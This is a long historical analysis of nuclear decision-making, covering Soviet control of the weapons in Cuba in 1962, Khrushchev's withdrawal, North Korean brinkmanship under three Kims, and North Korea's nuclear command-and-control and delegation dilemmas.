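At a conference in Havana in 1992, the retired Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov astonished the American participants by describing the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. He also said that Pliev had been free to use the Luna rockets against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. If that was true in late October, an American landing could have started a nuclear war without a further decision by Khrushchev.

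The documents make this doubtful. Kramer (1995) points out in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that the General Staff drafted an order giving Pliev this authority but that the order never took effect.

| Date | Instruction on nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Draft order letting Pliev decide on tactical weapons if he was cut off from Moscow; Malinovsky never signed it |
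| 22 October | Repel any landing without the missiles or the nuclear warheads |
| 27 October | No use of nuclear weapons by missile, cruise missile, Luna or aircraft without orders from Moscow |
| About 5 November | Tactical warheads to remain in Cuba under Pliev's command |
| 20 November | Ship all tactical warheads back to the Soviet Union |

Pliev may have had spoken permission from Khrushchev in the summer to order a nuclear strike from Cuba, as Gribkov claimed, but the telegram of 22 October overrode it. Malinovsky repeated the ban "categorically" on 27 October, in another telegram in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. From the first night of the public crisis, only Moscow had the right to order such a strike.

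Soviet officers in Cuba could have fired the tactical nuclear weapons without authorization, because they had both the warheads and the means of delivering them, and the warheads had no electronic locks. Under an American bombardment, with communications cut, the ban on unauthorized use would have depended on the officers' obedience. Statsenko wrote afterwards that his men were ready to die carrying out any order from the party. That makes unauthorized use seem less likely, but it also means, as Radchenko and Zubok note, that none of them was likely to refuse an order to fire.

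The larger missiles took longer to prepare. Soviet crews stored the R-12 warheads between 70 and 300 miles from the launchers and would have needed 14 to 24 hours to bring them up by truck. On 27 October Statsenko had some of them moved closer to the most distant regiment, which cut the delay to ten hours. The same day, his superiors were trying to reduce tensions. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) ordered Pliev, code-named PAVLOV, to stop all work on the missile sites, but in the next sentence he told him to work only at night.

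The tactical warheads stayed in Cuba for more than three weeks after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In early November Malinovsky told Pliev that their removal had not yet come up for discussion. Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev had sent to Havana to manage the withdrawal, found Castro furious and unpredictable, and Malinovsky ordered the warheads home on 20 November. Two days later Mikoyan told Castro that Soviet law forbade leaving nuclear weapons with another country, but he appears to have made the law up.

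### The decision to withdraw

Khrushchev proposed a retreat at a Presidium meeting on 25 October, less than three days after Kennedy's speech. A second note-taker, Aleksei Serov, recorded the meeting more fully than Malin did. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), Khrushchev says the Soviets may have to dismantle the missiles, "Because if we fire, they will also fire." In return, he wanted an American promise not to attack Cuba. He insisted that this was neither capitulation nor cowardice, joked that Kennedy was the frightened one, and suggested that the missiles could return later if necessary.

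Every member of the Presidium supported Khrushchev in October, just as every member had supported sending the missiles in May. Because the body was unanimous both times, its votes reveal little about what members thought, though they may well have been relieved by October.

On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering the exchange. By the time the Presidium met on 27 October, he thought the Americans would probably not invade, although he admitted that he could not be certain. "Did we commit a mistake or not?" Malin wrote in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), and added that they could judge this later. Khrushchev thought the Soviet Union would win if the Americans also gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan. He dictated a new letter that also demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey, and Moscow radio broadcast it that afternoon.

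The next day Khrushchev gave way. *Presidium Protocol 63* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1962) records him saying that Soviet forces have orders to retaliate if attacked, and then that "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." The evening before, in Washington, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey if Moscow kept the promise secret. The New York Review of Books attributes the agreement to Dobrynin's report of the meeting. But Malin placed the discussion of that report in a later session, after Khrushchev had begun dictating his acceptance. The Turkish concession probably did more to help him present the retreat as a bargain than to persuade him to retreat.

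Khrushchev explained himself to Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak communist leader, on 30 October. According to the *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he said that the Soviets were "truly on the verge of war" and had no time for channels slower than radio. He also claimed victory, since Cuba was safe, and mocked Mao's favourite phrase by saying that imperialism was not a paper tiger but a tiger that "can give you a nice bite in the backside".

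Khrushchev was not fully candid with Novotný. He said that he had dropped the demand about Turkey because Kennedy would have had to consult NATO, and left out the secret promise. He also said that the missiles had little military importance because he could hit the United States from elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the risks he had taken to send them. His fear is easier to believe than his account of the bargain, because he had expressed much the same fear to his colleagues in private on 22 and 25 October, before he needed an excuse for retreating.

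### Castro's letter

During the night of 26 to 27 October, Castro wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within one to three days. He argued that if the Americans invaded Cuba to occupy it, the Soviet Union must not give them the chance to strike first with nuclear weapons and should eliminate the danger for good, however terrible that would be. He was asking for a nuclear attack on the United States in response to a conventional invasion.

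Khrushchev told Novotný that Castro's letter had left the Soviet leaders "completely aghast". In a dictation that day, he wondered whether Castro had temporarily gone mad or simply had no brains. He argued against the proposal for a first strike, saying that no such strike could disarm the other side because some missiles would survive underground or on submarines. He added that millions of Soviet citizens would die in the retaliation and that Cuba would be the first to disappear.

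Khrushchev made the same case to Castro more gently. In his reply of 30 October, he wrote that a first strike would have started a thermonuclear world war and that Cuba would have burned in it. He said he understood Castro's reasons but thought the proposal was wrong. Castro answered that he had meant a strike only after an invasion had begun. Khrushchev had left out that condition when he described Castro's letter to Novotný, which made Castro sound more reckless and himself more sensible.

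Castro thought an invasion was certain, and he was willing to see Cuba destroyed. Khrushchev had put nuclear weapons there without knowing this about him. Khrushchev's decision in May to keep the missiles under Soviet command therefore mattered a great deal, although he seems to have made it for ordinary military reasons.

### Two events that no leader ordered

On the morning of 27 October, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Senior Soviet officers on the island gave the order without asking Moscow. Malinovsky reported the shootdown to Khrushchev as a necessary step to stop the Americans photographing Soviet positions, and Radchenko and Zubok find no sign in his report that he thought it might lead to war. By the next day Moscow had forbidden Pliev to use these missiles, and Malinovsky also told him to ground his fighters.

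The Soviet leadership had spent days tightening its control over nuclear weapons, but a conventional missile came closest to setting off an American attack. Malinovsky's ban could not prevent this because it covered only nuclear weapons.

The other event involved four Soviet submarines that had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 23 October the Presidium decided to keep them near the island, but Malin's notes from that session contain no instruction about the torpedoes. On 27 October American destroyers found one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know about its nuclear torpedo. The crew were suffering from extreme heat and could not contact Moscow.

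Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard B-59, said at another Havana conference, in 2002, that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war had started and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down, and the submarine surfaced. Some other veterans of the voyage doubt that Savitsky went so far, and Bernstein says only that a captain "apparently" came close to using the weapon. Even if Orlov exaggerated, the decision to fire was up to a few exhausted men whom neither Khrushchev nor Kennedy could reach.

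### How much depended on luck

Khrushchev was lucky before the crisis began, because storms and thick cloud hid the missile sites from American aircraft for weeks, though the delay also meant that more of the missiles were ready when Kennedy found out. He was lucky again that Kennedy chose a blockade, since many of Kennedy's advisers wanted an air strike. They would have had a stronger case if they had known how far the R-12 warheads were from their launchers.

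Luck explains much less about why Khrushchev gave up. On 25 October he was preparing to withdraw the missiles, two days before the B-59 incident, the loss of the U-2 and Castro's letter. These probably made him hurry and stop bargaining over Turkey, but he had already decided that the missiles in Cuba were not worth a war.

Khrushchev accepted the American terms on Sunday, 28 October. Kennedy's military advisers were telling him that it would be imprudent to delay an air strike beyond the next day. Khrushchev had compared his method to filling a glass to the brim, but in Cuba other people were also raising the risk of war. If Savitsky had fired his torpedo, or if Kennedy had responded to the loss of the U-2 by bombing the anti-aircraft sites, Khrushchev's wish to avoid war might have made no difference.

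### Khrushchev's removal in October 1964

Khrushchev's colleagues called him back from holiday and forced him out at a Presidium meeting on 13 and 14 October 1964. One of them, Dmitry Polyansky, had prepared a long indictment, which he may never have read out. In it, he accused Khrushchev of bringing the world to the edge of nuclear war over Cuba and frightening himself. He wrote that the Soviet Union then had to accept American demands, including the humiliation of letting the Americans inspect its ships. He also listed the threats over Suez and Berlin.

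Cuba was only one of the charges against Khrushchev when his colleagues removed him, and probably not the main one. They were angrier about poor harvests, his constant reorganizations of the party, and the way he insulted them and made decisions without them. A few days later, *Pravda* condemned "hare-brained scheming" without naming him or mentioning the missiles. His son Sergei, in American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved the World*, treats the story that Khrushchev was defeated in Cuba and soon fell from power as part of an American myth. Sergei was defending his father, but his account is supported by the fact that Khrushchev stayed in power for two years after the crisis.

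The Presidium did very little to restrain Khrushchev before the crisis. It had the power to reject his plan, and one of its most senior members had correctly warned him what would go wrong. Its only check was to make approval conditional on Castro's consent. The job of judging whether the missiles could be hidden went to a marshal who gave Khrushchev the answer he wanted. Once the crisis began, Mikoyan probably did help to restrain him, first over tactical weapons and then over the blockade, but Khrushchev was already frightened by then.

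The possibility of removal may even have made the gamble more attractive. Radchenko and Zubok argue that Khrushchev feared accusations of incompetence in Moscow if the Americans overthrew Castro, so doing nothing was politically risky too. A ruler whom nobody could dismiss might have found it easier to accept the loss of Cuba. Polyansky and Leonid Brezhnev, who later helped dismiss Khrushchev, had both spoken at the meeting of 24 May 1962 and approved the plan with everyone else. Brezhnev succeeded him as party leader.

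## North Korea's threats and conduct in crises

North Korea, like Cuba, depended on a Soviet promise of protection, and when Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962, Kim Il-sung concluded that he could not rely on it. Over the following decades he, his son and his grandson seized an American ship, killed American and South Korean soldiers, and threatened to burn Seoul and fire missiles towards Guam. None of these crises led to war, sometimes because the Kims backed down and sometimes because their opponents chose not to retaliate.

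### Evidence without meeting notes

Historians of the Kims have nothing like Malin's Presidium notes. For the 1960s they use reports by Soviet and eastern European diplomats, whom North Korean officials often met when seeking aid. For later crises they depend on foreign negotiators, defectors, state media and what North Korea's forces did.

State media show what the leadership wanted people to hear. In May 2003 the state news agency, KCNA (2003), compared American complaints about the nuclear program to a thief attacking his victim with a club. Official books are even less reliable. The Foreign Languages Publishing House's *Anecdotes of Kim Jong Il's Life* (2012) includes stories of bad weather clearing whenever Kim Jong-il arrives and a broken tractor door opening only for him. It also describes his behavior in three crises. These stories are poor evidence of what he did, but they show which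 qualities his government wanted people to admire.

Defectors can speak more freely, but few were involved in nuclear decisions, and their claims may reach the public through South Korean intelligence. In 1997 a Seoul newspaper quoted Hwang Jang-yop, a former party secretary, as saying that North Korea could turn the South into a "sea of flames" and scorch Japan in a nuclear attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Defector Suggests N. Korea Has Atom Arms, Paper Says*, the South Korean intelligence agency said Hwang had made the claims in a secret report before he defected, but would not explain how it had obtained the report.

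### What Kim Il-sung learned from Cuba

Kim Il-sung asked Khrushchev for a defence treaty in January 1959, a few months after the last Chinese troops left North Korea. Khrushchev found reasons to delay and signed only in July 1961. In *North Korea and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian James Person uses documents from North Korea's former allies to show how the Soviet retreat from Cuba destroyed what confidence Kim had in the treaty. The North Koreans said that Khrushchev had "betrayed Cuba". In 1965 a North Korean deputy premier told Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that after Cuba his country could not count on the Soviet Union to defend it.

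On 1 November 1962, four days after Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms, Kim told the Soviet ambassador that North Korea's cities and coasts were poorly defended. He asked for more than 100 million rubles' worth of weapons on credit, including submarines, fighter aircraft and twelve batteries of anti-aircraft missiles. The Soviet government offered to sell him the weapons but refused credit. A week after his delegation came home, the party adopted a policy of arming the whole population, fortifying the country, training every soldier to take on a higher rank and modernizing the army's weapons. By February 1963, Hungarian diplomats were reporting that workers were digging air-raid shelters in the mountains.

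Cuba was not the only cause of this change. The party had already begun moving resources into defence in May 1961, after General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea. Kim might also have relied on the Soviet Union for longer if it had given him the weapons. Describing the defence burden in 1965, he and his deputy said that the country was keeping 900,000 men in the army and police, and that after more than four years it had met less than half the goals of its seven-year plan. They had reason to exaggerate, because they were repairing relations with Moscow and wanted its leaders to feel responsible.

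Kim also had ambitions in the South. A writer in Asia Times argues that his build-up was both offensive and defensive, and that he largely feared the consequences of his own aggressive policies. A ruler planning to attack South Korea needed strong defences against the American response.

The story of the Soviet betrayal long outlasted the quarrel with Moscow. Kim Myong-chol, a Tokyo-based supporter of the regime, calls Khrushchev's conduct "treachery" in *Kim Jong Il* (2001), which Pyongyang's state publisher issued in English. In his telling, Kim Il-sung had to choose between becoming America's "dog" and remaining a "wolf" that trusted nobody. Person traces the later nuclear program partly to this search for self-reliance.

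Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962 because he thought the island was not worth a nuclear war, and he would probably have made the same judgment about North Korea. Kim Il Sung therefore had good reason to worry. Khrushchev's caution reduced the danger of war, but it also gave Kim a reason to want his own nuclear weapons.

### The Pueblo and the axe killings

In the late 1960s North Korean forces carried out raids and other provocations against the South nearly once a day, according to Person. On 21 January 1968, 31 North Korean commandos trying to kill President Park came close to the presidential residence in Seoul. Two days later the North Korean navy seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, killing one of its 83 crew. The United States said the ship was in international waters, but North Korea said it had entered North Korean waters.

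President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft carriers to the area and called up reservists. But the United States was already fighting in Vietnam, and an attack on North Korea would have endangered the crew, so he negotiated. Kim asked the Soviet Union for help in case the Americans attacked. That April, Leonid Brezhnev told the Central Committee that Soviet leaders had urged restraint and reminded Kim that their treaty was defensive. Like Mao at Jinmen ten years earlier, Kim had not consulted his ally before starting a crisis that could draw it in.

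After eleven months, an American general signed a confession that North Korea had written, but first he read out a statement that it was false. Kim then released the 82 survivors and kept the ship. The *Anecdotes* book claims that Kim Jong-il, then in his twenties, had advised his father to do this. In April 1969, North Korean fighters shot down an American EC-121 spy plane, killing all 31 people on board, and President Nixon decided not to retaliate.

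The Americans responded much more firmly in 1976. On 18 August a work party began trimming a poplar that blocked the view between guard posts at Panmunjom, in the jointly controlled area on the border. North Korean soldiers told them to stop, then attacked with axes and clubs and killed two American officers. It is not known whether Kim Il-sung or his son ordered the attack.

Three days later American and South Korean troops went back and cut the tree down, with helicopters, fighters and B-52 bombers overhead and an aircraft carrier offshore. The North Korean soldiers watched but did not shoot. Within hours Kim Il-sung sent the American-led command a message calling the killings "regretful".

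In the official anecdotes, by contrast, four North Korean guards defend themselves against more than 40 attackers, and Kim Jong-il calmly listens to music while his officials worry about war. He tells one of them that the Americans talk big but are afraid to fight. Neither anecdote about the crisis mentions his father's message or what happened to the tree. The omissions suggest that a leader who expressed regret under American pressure did not fit the image of courage the publisher wanted.

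The difference between 1968 and 1976 suggests that Kim Il-sung paid close attention to what he could get away with. In 1968 he had hostages and the Americans were busy elsewhere, so he held out for eleven months, but in 1976 he gave way in three days because he had nothing to bargain with and American bombers were flying towards the border. He could not have been sure of the outcome either time, because it depended on how the American president reacted to the killing of American servicemen.

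### The reactor crisis of 1993 and 1994

By the early 1990s the Soviet Union had collapsed, and North Korea had lost most of the aid it still depended on. The press told people to eat only two meals a day, according to a book extract from the publisher Macmillan. The extract describes a two-track strategy in which the Kims wanted a lasting accommodation with the United States but were also building missiles and nuclear weapons that they could either keep or trade away.

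Outsiders could not be sure which Kim was in charge. Kim Il-sung was still president, but *Kim Chong-il’s Erratic Decision-Making and North Korea’s Strategic Culture* (2010) notes that his son became supreme commander of the army in December 1991 and chairman of the National Defence Commission in April 1993.

The crisis began when the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two more sites because its inspectors suspected that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The United States and South Korea were also about to hold a large military exercise. On 8 March 1993 Kim Jong-il ordered the country into a state of readiness for war. According to the official account, he told the General Staff that they would "lead the Americans by the nose", and the frightened enemy soon went home. Four days later, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation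 Treaty, under which it had promised not to build a bomb. In June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it in return for talks with the United States.

In March 1994 a North Korean negotiator told his South Korean counterpart that Seoul would become a "sea of fire" if war came. In May North Korea began removing fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and its removal made it much harder for inspectors to work out how much plutonium North Korea had produced earlier. President Bill Clinton sought sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war, and the Pentagon prepared a plan to bomb the reactor.

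On 16 June Clinton and his advisers were discussing whether to send more troops to South Korea when the former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. He had persuaded Kim Il-sung to freeze the program and return to talks. Kim died three weeks later, and in October his son's government signed an agreement to freeze and eventually dismantle North Korea's plutonium reactors in exchange for fuel oil, two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and a path to normal relations.

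This was the Kims' most successful use of brinkmanship, since they got a valuable offer for a program that had not yet produced a tested weapon. But they nearly went too far, because if Clinton had sent the reinforcements before Carter called, the North Koreans might have mistaken them for preparations to attack, as Mao did with the Soviet delegation's flight in 1969.

Kim Myong-chol's book presents the method as Kim Jong-il's considered view of war. He writes that a country fully prepared to fight can win by psychological and diplomatic means alone. He also says Kim Jong-il considered nuclear weapons "useless things", since countries that had them had not dared to use them in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf. The book was published in Pyongyang five years before Kim Jong-il tested a nuclear weapon. It predicted that the 1994 agreement would bring normal relations with Washington by about 2003.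 Instead, the agreement collapsed in a dispute over uranium enrichment, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

### The threat to destroy the earth

Kim Jong-il reportedly said of a possible war, "If we lose, I will destroy the world," which suggests a much more dangerous attitude. The remark is often quoted from the journalist Bradley Martin's 2004 book on the Kim family. Reviewing the book, the National Review (2005) admitted that the remark was army "scuttlebutt", or gossip, from a military defector, but thought it was in character.

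In a longer version of the story, set in the early 1990s, Kim Il-sung asks his generals what would happen if North Korea lost a war with the United States. The generals hesitate, and Kim Jong-il answers that he would destroy the earth, because an earth without Korea would be no use. No contemporary record of the conversation is available. The story also flatters Kim Jong-il, who answers boldly while older soldiers hesitate, much as he does in the official anecdotes. He may have said something similar, or soldiers may have invented the remark and passed it on.

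It sounds like Kim, but that is weak evidence, because much of what outsiders know of his character also comes from defectors. Martin (2005) considered whether Kim was insane, and his title, *Kim Jong Il May Be Crazy ... Like a Fox*, suggests that he found Kim more cunning than mad.

Even if the quotation is accurate, Kim was describing only what he would do after losing a war. He could have meant it and still been careful to avoid a war, and he would have had good reason to want his enemies to hear it. In the early 1990s he also had no tested bomb and no missile that could reach the United States. The remark is much less well sourced than Mao's about half of humanity, and it is weak evidence of how Kim would have acted.

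### Two attacks in 2010

By 2010 Kim Jong-il had tested two nuclear devices and was in poor health after a stroke. On 26 March an explosion sank the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship, and killed 46 sailors. A South Korean investigation with foreign experts concluded that a North Korean submarine had torpedoed it. North Korea denied this. The South Korean president, Lee Myung-bak, cut off most trade with the North but did not attack it.

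On 23 November North Korean artillery fired about 170 shells at the island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. This time North Korea admitted the attack and said it was responding to a South Korean firing exercise in North Korean waters. South Korean marines fired back, and Lee's government considered air strikes. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that the South's first plans for retaliation were disproportionately aggressive and that American leaders spent days on the phone trying to calm their ally. On 20 December South Korea held another firing exercise on the island. North Korea had threatened to retaliate, but then announced that the exercise was not worth reacting to.

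Kim Jong-il had again stopped when the other side was ready to hit back harder. But he could not have known that the Americans would restrain South Korea in November.

Many observers thought Kim Jong-il was trying to build a military reputation for his son Kim Jong-un, who first appeared in public as his heir in September 2010, between the two attacks. The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence. It is also unclear whether the bomb made Kim Jong-il bolder, since his father, Kim Il-sung, had tried to kill one South Korean president in 1968 and another in Burma in 1983, long before North Korea had a nuclear weapon.

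### The missile tests of 2017 and the summits

Kim Jong-un took larger nuclear risks than his father, although he killed fewer people in border attacks. In July 2017 North Korea tested its first two intercontinental missiles. When President Donald Trump promised "fire and fury" if North Korea kept threatening the United States, the North Korean army announced a plan to fire four missiles into the sea near the American island of Guam. A few days later state media reported that Kim had studied the plan and decided to watch the Americans a little longer. At the end of August his forces fired a missile over Japan, in a direction away from Guam.

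On 3 September North Korea tested what it called a hydrogen bomb, by far its most powerful device. Trump told the United Nations that the United States might have to "totally destroy" North Korea. Kim replied in his own name, which was unusual, and his foreign minister suggested that Kim might explode a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, though he never did. In November North Korea tested a missile that could probably reach any part of the continental United States, and Kim announced that his nuclear force was complete.

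Kim then turned to diplomacy. He sent athletes to the Winter Olympics in South Korea, stopped nuclear and long-range missile tests, and met Trump in Singapore in June 2018. They signed a vague promise to work towards removing nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula, and Trump suspended some military exercises. In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close the Yongbyon site if the United States lifted the main sanctions. Trump wanted him to give up more, and they left without an agreement.

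Trump's threats and the sanctions may have helped persuade Kim to negotiate. But the timing also suggests that he had planned to do so once he had a missile that could reach the United States. By then he had the weapons he wanted and could stop testing without losing any of them.

Accounts of Kim Jong Un's private remarks come from the American side. According to Bob Woodward's *Rage* (2020), Kim told Mike Pompeo, who was preparing the first summit, that he had been ready for war in 2017 and that the two countries had come very close. Pompeo later told an associate that he never knew whether this was true or a bluff. Andrew Kim, a CIA official who accompanied Pompeo to Pyongyang, recalled Kim Jong Un saying that he was a father and did not want his children to carry nuclear weapons on their backs all their lives. Pompeo wrote in his memoirs that Kim Jong Un wanted American troops to stay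 in South Korea because they protected him from China.

These remarks are better sourced than the one about destroying the earth, since named officials heard at least some of them directly. But they were also part of a negotiation, and Kim may have spoken as a worried father to get sanctions lifted and said he was ready to fight to win respect. His conduct fits the remark about fighting better than the one about fatherhood, because North Korea kept producing material for bombs during the summits.

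### Bargaining, display or readiness to fight

The record best fits calculated brinkmanship. The Kims obtained an apology in 1968, a valuable agreement in 1994, and in 2018 a meeting with an American president, which neither earlier Kim had managed to get. They usually chose targets that made retaliation difficult, such as a lone ship or an island close to their own guns. They also gave way when the other side prepared to use force, as in 1976 and December 2010. But brinkmanship does not explain every attack well. North Korea denied sinking the *Cheonan*, so it could hardly demand anything in return, and it gained nothing from the axe killings.

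Domestic politics may explain some of these cases. The historian Mitchell Lerner argues that Kim Il-sung seized the *Pueblo* largely to show North Koreans that he was strong at a time of economic trouble. Official books still celebrated the seizure decades later. A leader who mainly wanted a victory to show his people would not need concessions. He would also find it easier to retreat, because he controls what his people hear and could lie about how a crisis ended, as the *Anecdotes* do about 1976. Khrushchev, by contrast, had to explain his retreat from Cuba to colleagues who knew what had happened and could dismiss him.

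It is harder to judge whether the Kims were ready to fight a major war. All three stopped before a crisis became one, but they may never have intended to go further, or nobody may have struck them hard enough to make them. The Americans did not bomb North Korea in 1968 or 1994, and they talked the South Koreans out of heavier strikes in 2010, so nobody has seen how a Kim with nuclear weapons behaves under serious attack.

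### When Kim Jong-un might use the bomb

The National Intelligence Council's *North Korea* (2023) sets out American intelligence agencies' joint judgment that Kim is unlikely to use nuclear weapons unless he believes both that his regime is in peril and that conventional or chemical weapons cannot achieve his strategic goals. The estimate considers three ways he might use a growing arsenal up to 2030.

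| Strategy | What would make it more likely | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion: threats and perhaps limited non-nuclear attacks, with the bomb discouraging retaliation | Confidence that threats will bring gains and that he can keep a clash from growing | Most likely |
| Offence: force, possibly including nuclear weapons, to dominate the South | Confidence that he can beat the South, deter the United States and keep China's support; a "now or never" crisis | Much less likely |
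| Defence: the bomb purely as a deterrent, without threats or attacks | Satisfaction with the deterrent; a wish for trade and arms control | Very unlikely |

The agencies thought Kim might take greater conventional risks because he expected the bomb to protect him. The Pentagon had raised the same concern in a report on events up to December 2017. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD* (2018), the Pentagon said nuclear weapons might allow more frequent coercion and further increase Kim's tolerance for risk. The Washington research institute CSIS, in *North Korea*, places more emphasis on ambition, arguing that Kim's main security aim is to coerce and dominate the South.

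Thae Yong-ho, a senior North Korean diplomat who defected from the embassy in London in 2016, told reporters that Kim Jong-un would use nuclear weapons at any sign of a tank or an imminent American threat, according to *Kim Jong-un 'desperate' to develop nuclear weapons and willing to use them* (Osborne, 2017). The Independent reported that he also said Kim would "press the button" against Los Angeles if his rule were threatened. Thae knew the political system well, but as a diplomat in London he was unlikely to have seen war plans.

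Thae and the intelligence agencies agree that Kim would use the bomb to save his rule, but they differ over how much evidence of danger he would need. This matters in a crisis because, during an exercise or after a limited strike, Kim could make the same kind of mistake Mao made in 1969, with many more weapons than Mao had then. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* cites outside estimates that he may have assembled about 50 warheads and has enough material for up to 90.

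### Leaders who had no bomb

Kim's government explains his refusal to disarm by pointing to rulers who had no nuclear weapons. After North Korea's fourth nuclear test in January 2016, state media said that Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programs. Gaddafi had agreed to give up his program in December 2003, and rebels killed him in 2011 after months of NATO air strikes. When Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, the North Korean foreign ministry rejected the comparison and threatened to cancel the Singapore summit. In September 2025 Kim told his parliament that the world knew what the United States did to countries after making them disarm.

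Kim probably believes this, since the examples are real and his own life is at stake. But the examples cannot explain why North Korea first wanted the bomb, because it was producing plutonium long before either ruler fell. Saddam's fall even contradicted what Kim Jong-il had supposedly learned from the Gulf War. In his book, Kim Myong-chol counts that war among those showing that a small country with some high-technology weapons can defend itself against a large one, but an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam two years after the English edition appeared.

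The Soviet Union's thousands of nuclear weapons did not keep the Communist Party in power. *Saving Socialism* (2026), a study of North Korean newspapers and leaders' writings, finds that the main lesson North Korea's ruling party drew from the Soviet collapse was to strengthen indoctrination and preserve its system at all costs. The collapse also confirmed the party's belief in self-defence. The Kims thus wanted the bomb to protect against foreign enemies and indoctrination to keep North Koreans loyal.

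In January 2026, the day after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Kim Jong Un watched a missile launch and said that recent international events showed why North Korea needed its nuclear deterrent. At the Ninth Party Congress in February, he said that North Korea could get along with the United States if Washington dropped its hostile policy and respected North Korea's nuclear status, but he ruled out reconciliation with South Korea.

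At a party meeting in June, Kim said that steadily expanding his nuclear forces and exercising North Korea's position as a nuclear state was the only right way to deal with an unpredictable world. He blamed American greed for the worsening bloodshed in Europe and the Middle East, according to AsiaOne's *Kim says North Korea will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026). State media did not explain what "exercising" that position would mean. Kim also ordered more conventional weapons and faster work on a 10,000-ton missile cruiser.

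In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, presented a report saying that Kim Jong Un had "no intention" of trading away his nuclear weapons, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korean leader has ‘no intention’ of negotiating away nuclear weapons* (2025). His grandfather, Kim Il Sung, had agreed in 1994 to freeze a program that had not yet produced a tested bomb. By 2026 Kim Jong Un was offering the United States better relations only if it accepted his arsenal.

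## North Korea's rules for launching nuclear weapons

Kim Jong Un has sole legal command of North Korea's nuclear weapons. But in September 2022 his parliament passed a law requiring an automatic strike if an enemy attack endangers his command system, and in March 2026 it revised the constitution to let him delegate the launch decision. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, July 2026) estimates that the country has roughly 60 to 100 weapons and can make enough material for another 7 to 18 a year. As the arsenal grows, more officers will have to handle weapons that only Kim is supposed to be able to release.

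### Always and never

Governments want their nuclear weapons to fire whenever they give a proper order and never otherwise, but these aims conflict. If officers in the field can launch by themselves, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by cutting them off from the capital, but one of them may fire by mistake or against the leader's wishes. Locks, separate storage of warheads and several layers of approval reduce that danger, but they also slow the response, which gives an enemy time to destroy the weapons or kill the people who can release them.

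Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver discuss this "always/never dilemma" in a chapter of the book edited by Narang and Sagan. They point out that every leader has to delegate eventually, because somebody else has to fire the missile, so they classify states by when commanders gain the ability to use the weapons.

| Type of control | When commanders can fire | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delegative | At all times, including peacetime | Little except the officers' professionalism prevents an unauthorized launch |
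| Conditional | From early in a crisis | The enemy may mistake the preparations for an attack |
| Assertive | Only late in a crisis, after serious fighting | The enemy may kill the leaders before they give the order |

Conditional control gives officers the ability to fire just as information becomes unreliable, which makes it a less sensible compromise than it looks. It also gives them more influence when political leaders may be looking for a way out. The classification is based on the ability to fire, which can differ from the legal right to do so, as it did for the Soviet officers in Cuba.

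### Fear of enemies and of officers

Kim has unusually strong reasons to want both tight control and delegation. South Korea's Kill Chain plan is designed to destroy North Korean missiles before they can launch, and its Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation plan is designed to strike the North's leadership. If only Kim can order a launch, killing him or cutting his communications might disable the whole arsenal. His enemies would then have a reason to attack him early, and he would have a reason to delegate launch authority.

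But officers who can fire without Kim could start a war he does not want, or use the weapons as leverage against him in a power struggle. They could also take smaller steps without asking, as Lin Biao reportedly did in 1969 when he put China's missiles on alert. *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (Smith and Bernstein, 2022) notes that Kim has replaced his senior commanders far more often than his father or grandfather did, which suggests he does not trust them.

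Smith and Bernstein interviewed more than 20 specialists and examined how Kim might pass on a launch order. He could prepare one in advance and send it when he believed an attack on him was imminent. This would keep all authority with him, but it would fail if the attack surprised him. He could instead name a successor with a separate command post, who could also end the war if Kim died. But a named successor might become a rival, and might choose not to retaliate for Kim's death in order to survive.

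Kim could also rely on the army. He could decide to use nuclear weapons and leave the details to his officers, but he would have to survive long enough to make that decision. Or he could authorize them in advance to fire if they lost contact with him. Of these options, advance authorization offers the best protection against a surprise attack but carries the greatest risk of an unintended launch. It is also politically risky, because letting officers make the state's gravest decision may lead people to question why Kim must make all the others.

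Tactical nuclear weapons make it harder to decide whether to delegate launch authority. American forces would try to cut front-line units off from Pyongyang early in a war, and according to an article in the online magazine 19FortyFive, those units could hardly use nuclear artillery effectively without permission to fire it themselves. Smith and Bernstein saw some signs that Kim might give a few elite units control of short-range weapons while keeping control of long-range missiles himself, though they called the evidence murky.

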